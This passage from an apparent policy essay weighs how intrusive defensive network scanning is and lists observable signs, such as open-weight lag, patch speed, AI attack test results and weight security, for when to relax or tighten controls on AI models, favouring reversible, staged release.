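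Automated scanning of British networks is one of Cyber Shield's six planned functions. How intrusive it is depends on what the scanner can see and do. Checking whether a server runs an outdated version of PHP reveals very little about anyone, but reading its traffic to spot an attack can reveal a great deal. A scanner that can change the server without its owner's consent could also be abused or break something. Intrusiveness varies in biology too, where testing a city's sewage for new pathogens is much less intrusive than tracking each patient's contacts.

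Comparisons of controls should therefore count the surveillance a defense needs as part of the strength of a control regime. A government that drops its licensing rules for AI but starts reading everyone's network traffic has not clearly relaxed its controls. Defenses that work without identifying anyone, such as cleaner air or code proven correct, have an advantage because they don't need this surveillance.

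### Signs that controls should change

Most of what matters in this race is observable, at least roughly.

| What to watch | Reason to relax controls | Reason to tighten them |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag | It stays well above the time defenders need to install protection | It falls below that time |
| Hardware needed to run a dangerous model | Only large data centers can run it | It runs on a gaming computer |
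| Time from finding a serious flaw to repairing nearly all exposed systems | Days, including for volunteer-run and older software | Months, or no repair for older versions |
| Tests of AI attacks on networks with an active security team | The newest models nearly always fail | They often succeed |
| Biological defense | Nearly all DNA suppliers screen orders, and drills detect outbreaks early | A laboratory trial shows that an open-weight model greatly helps novices |
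| Security of model weights | Skilled testers repeatedly fail to steal them | A theft succeeds |

The table omits several popular figures because they are poor guides. The number of flaws found is weak evidence of safety, as Glasswing showed. The number of organizations with access to a defensive model measures effort rather than results. A few months with few attacks can mean that defenses work or that attackers are still learning to use the tools, as they apparently were before attacks with automated frameworks rose in the autumn of 2026.

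Deciding whether to relax controls requires a forecast of both N and N* over several years, with a margin for error, because N can overtake N* after the decision. Suppose that lifting controls would bring N to 10,000, that N would then double every year, and that N* is 15,000 and has stopped growing. N would pass N* after seven months, and nobody could recall the published models.

However, demanding certainty would make every control permanent, which has its own dangers. Governments can avoid some of this problem by starting with reversible steps. For example, when Anthropic extended access from about 50 organizations to about 200, it could close the new accounts if something went wrong. A developer could then offer the same abilities to thousands of vetted users, track the figures in the table, and only then consider publishing the weights.

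The steps can also differ by ability as long as the model stays behind an interface. For example, a company could allow more security research and still block dangerous biology. This is much harder once the weights are public, so the decision to publish has to meet the lowest N* among all the attacks the model could help with, even if its developer only cares about software.

Tightening controls should need less evidence than publishing, because it is easier to undo. It also has to happen quickly. If a dangerous ability appears just after a yearly review and open-weight models match it four months later, the next review comes eight months too late.
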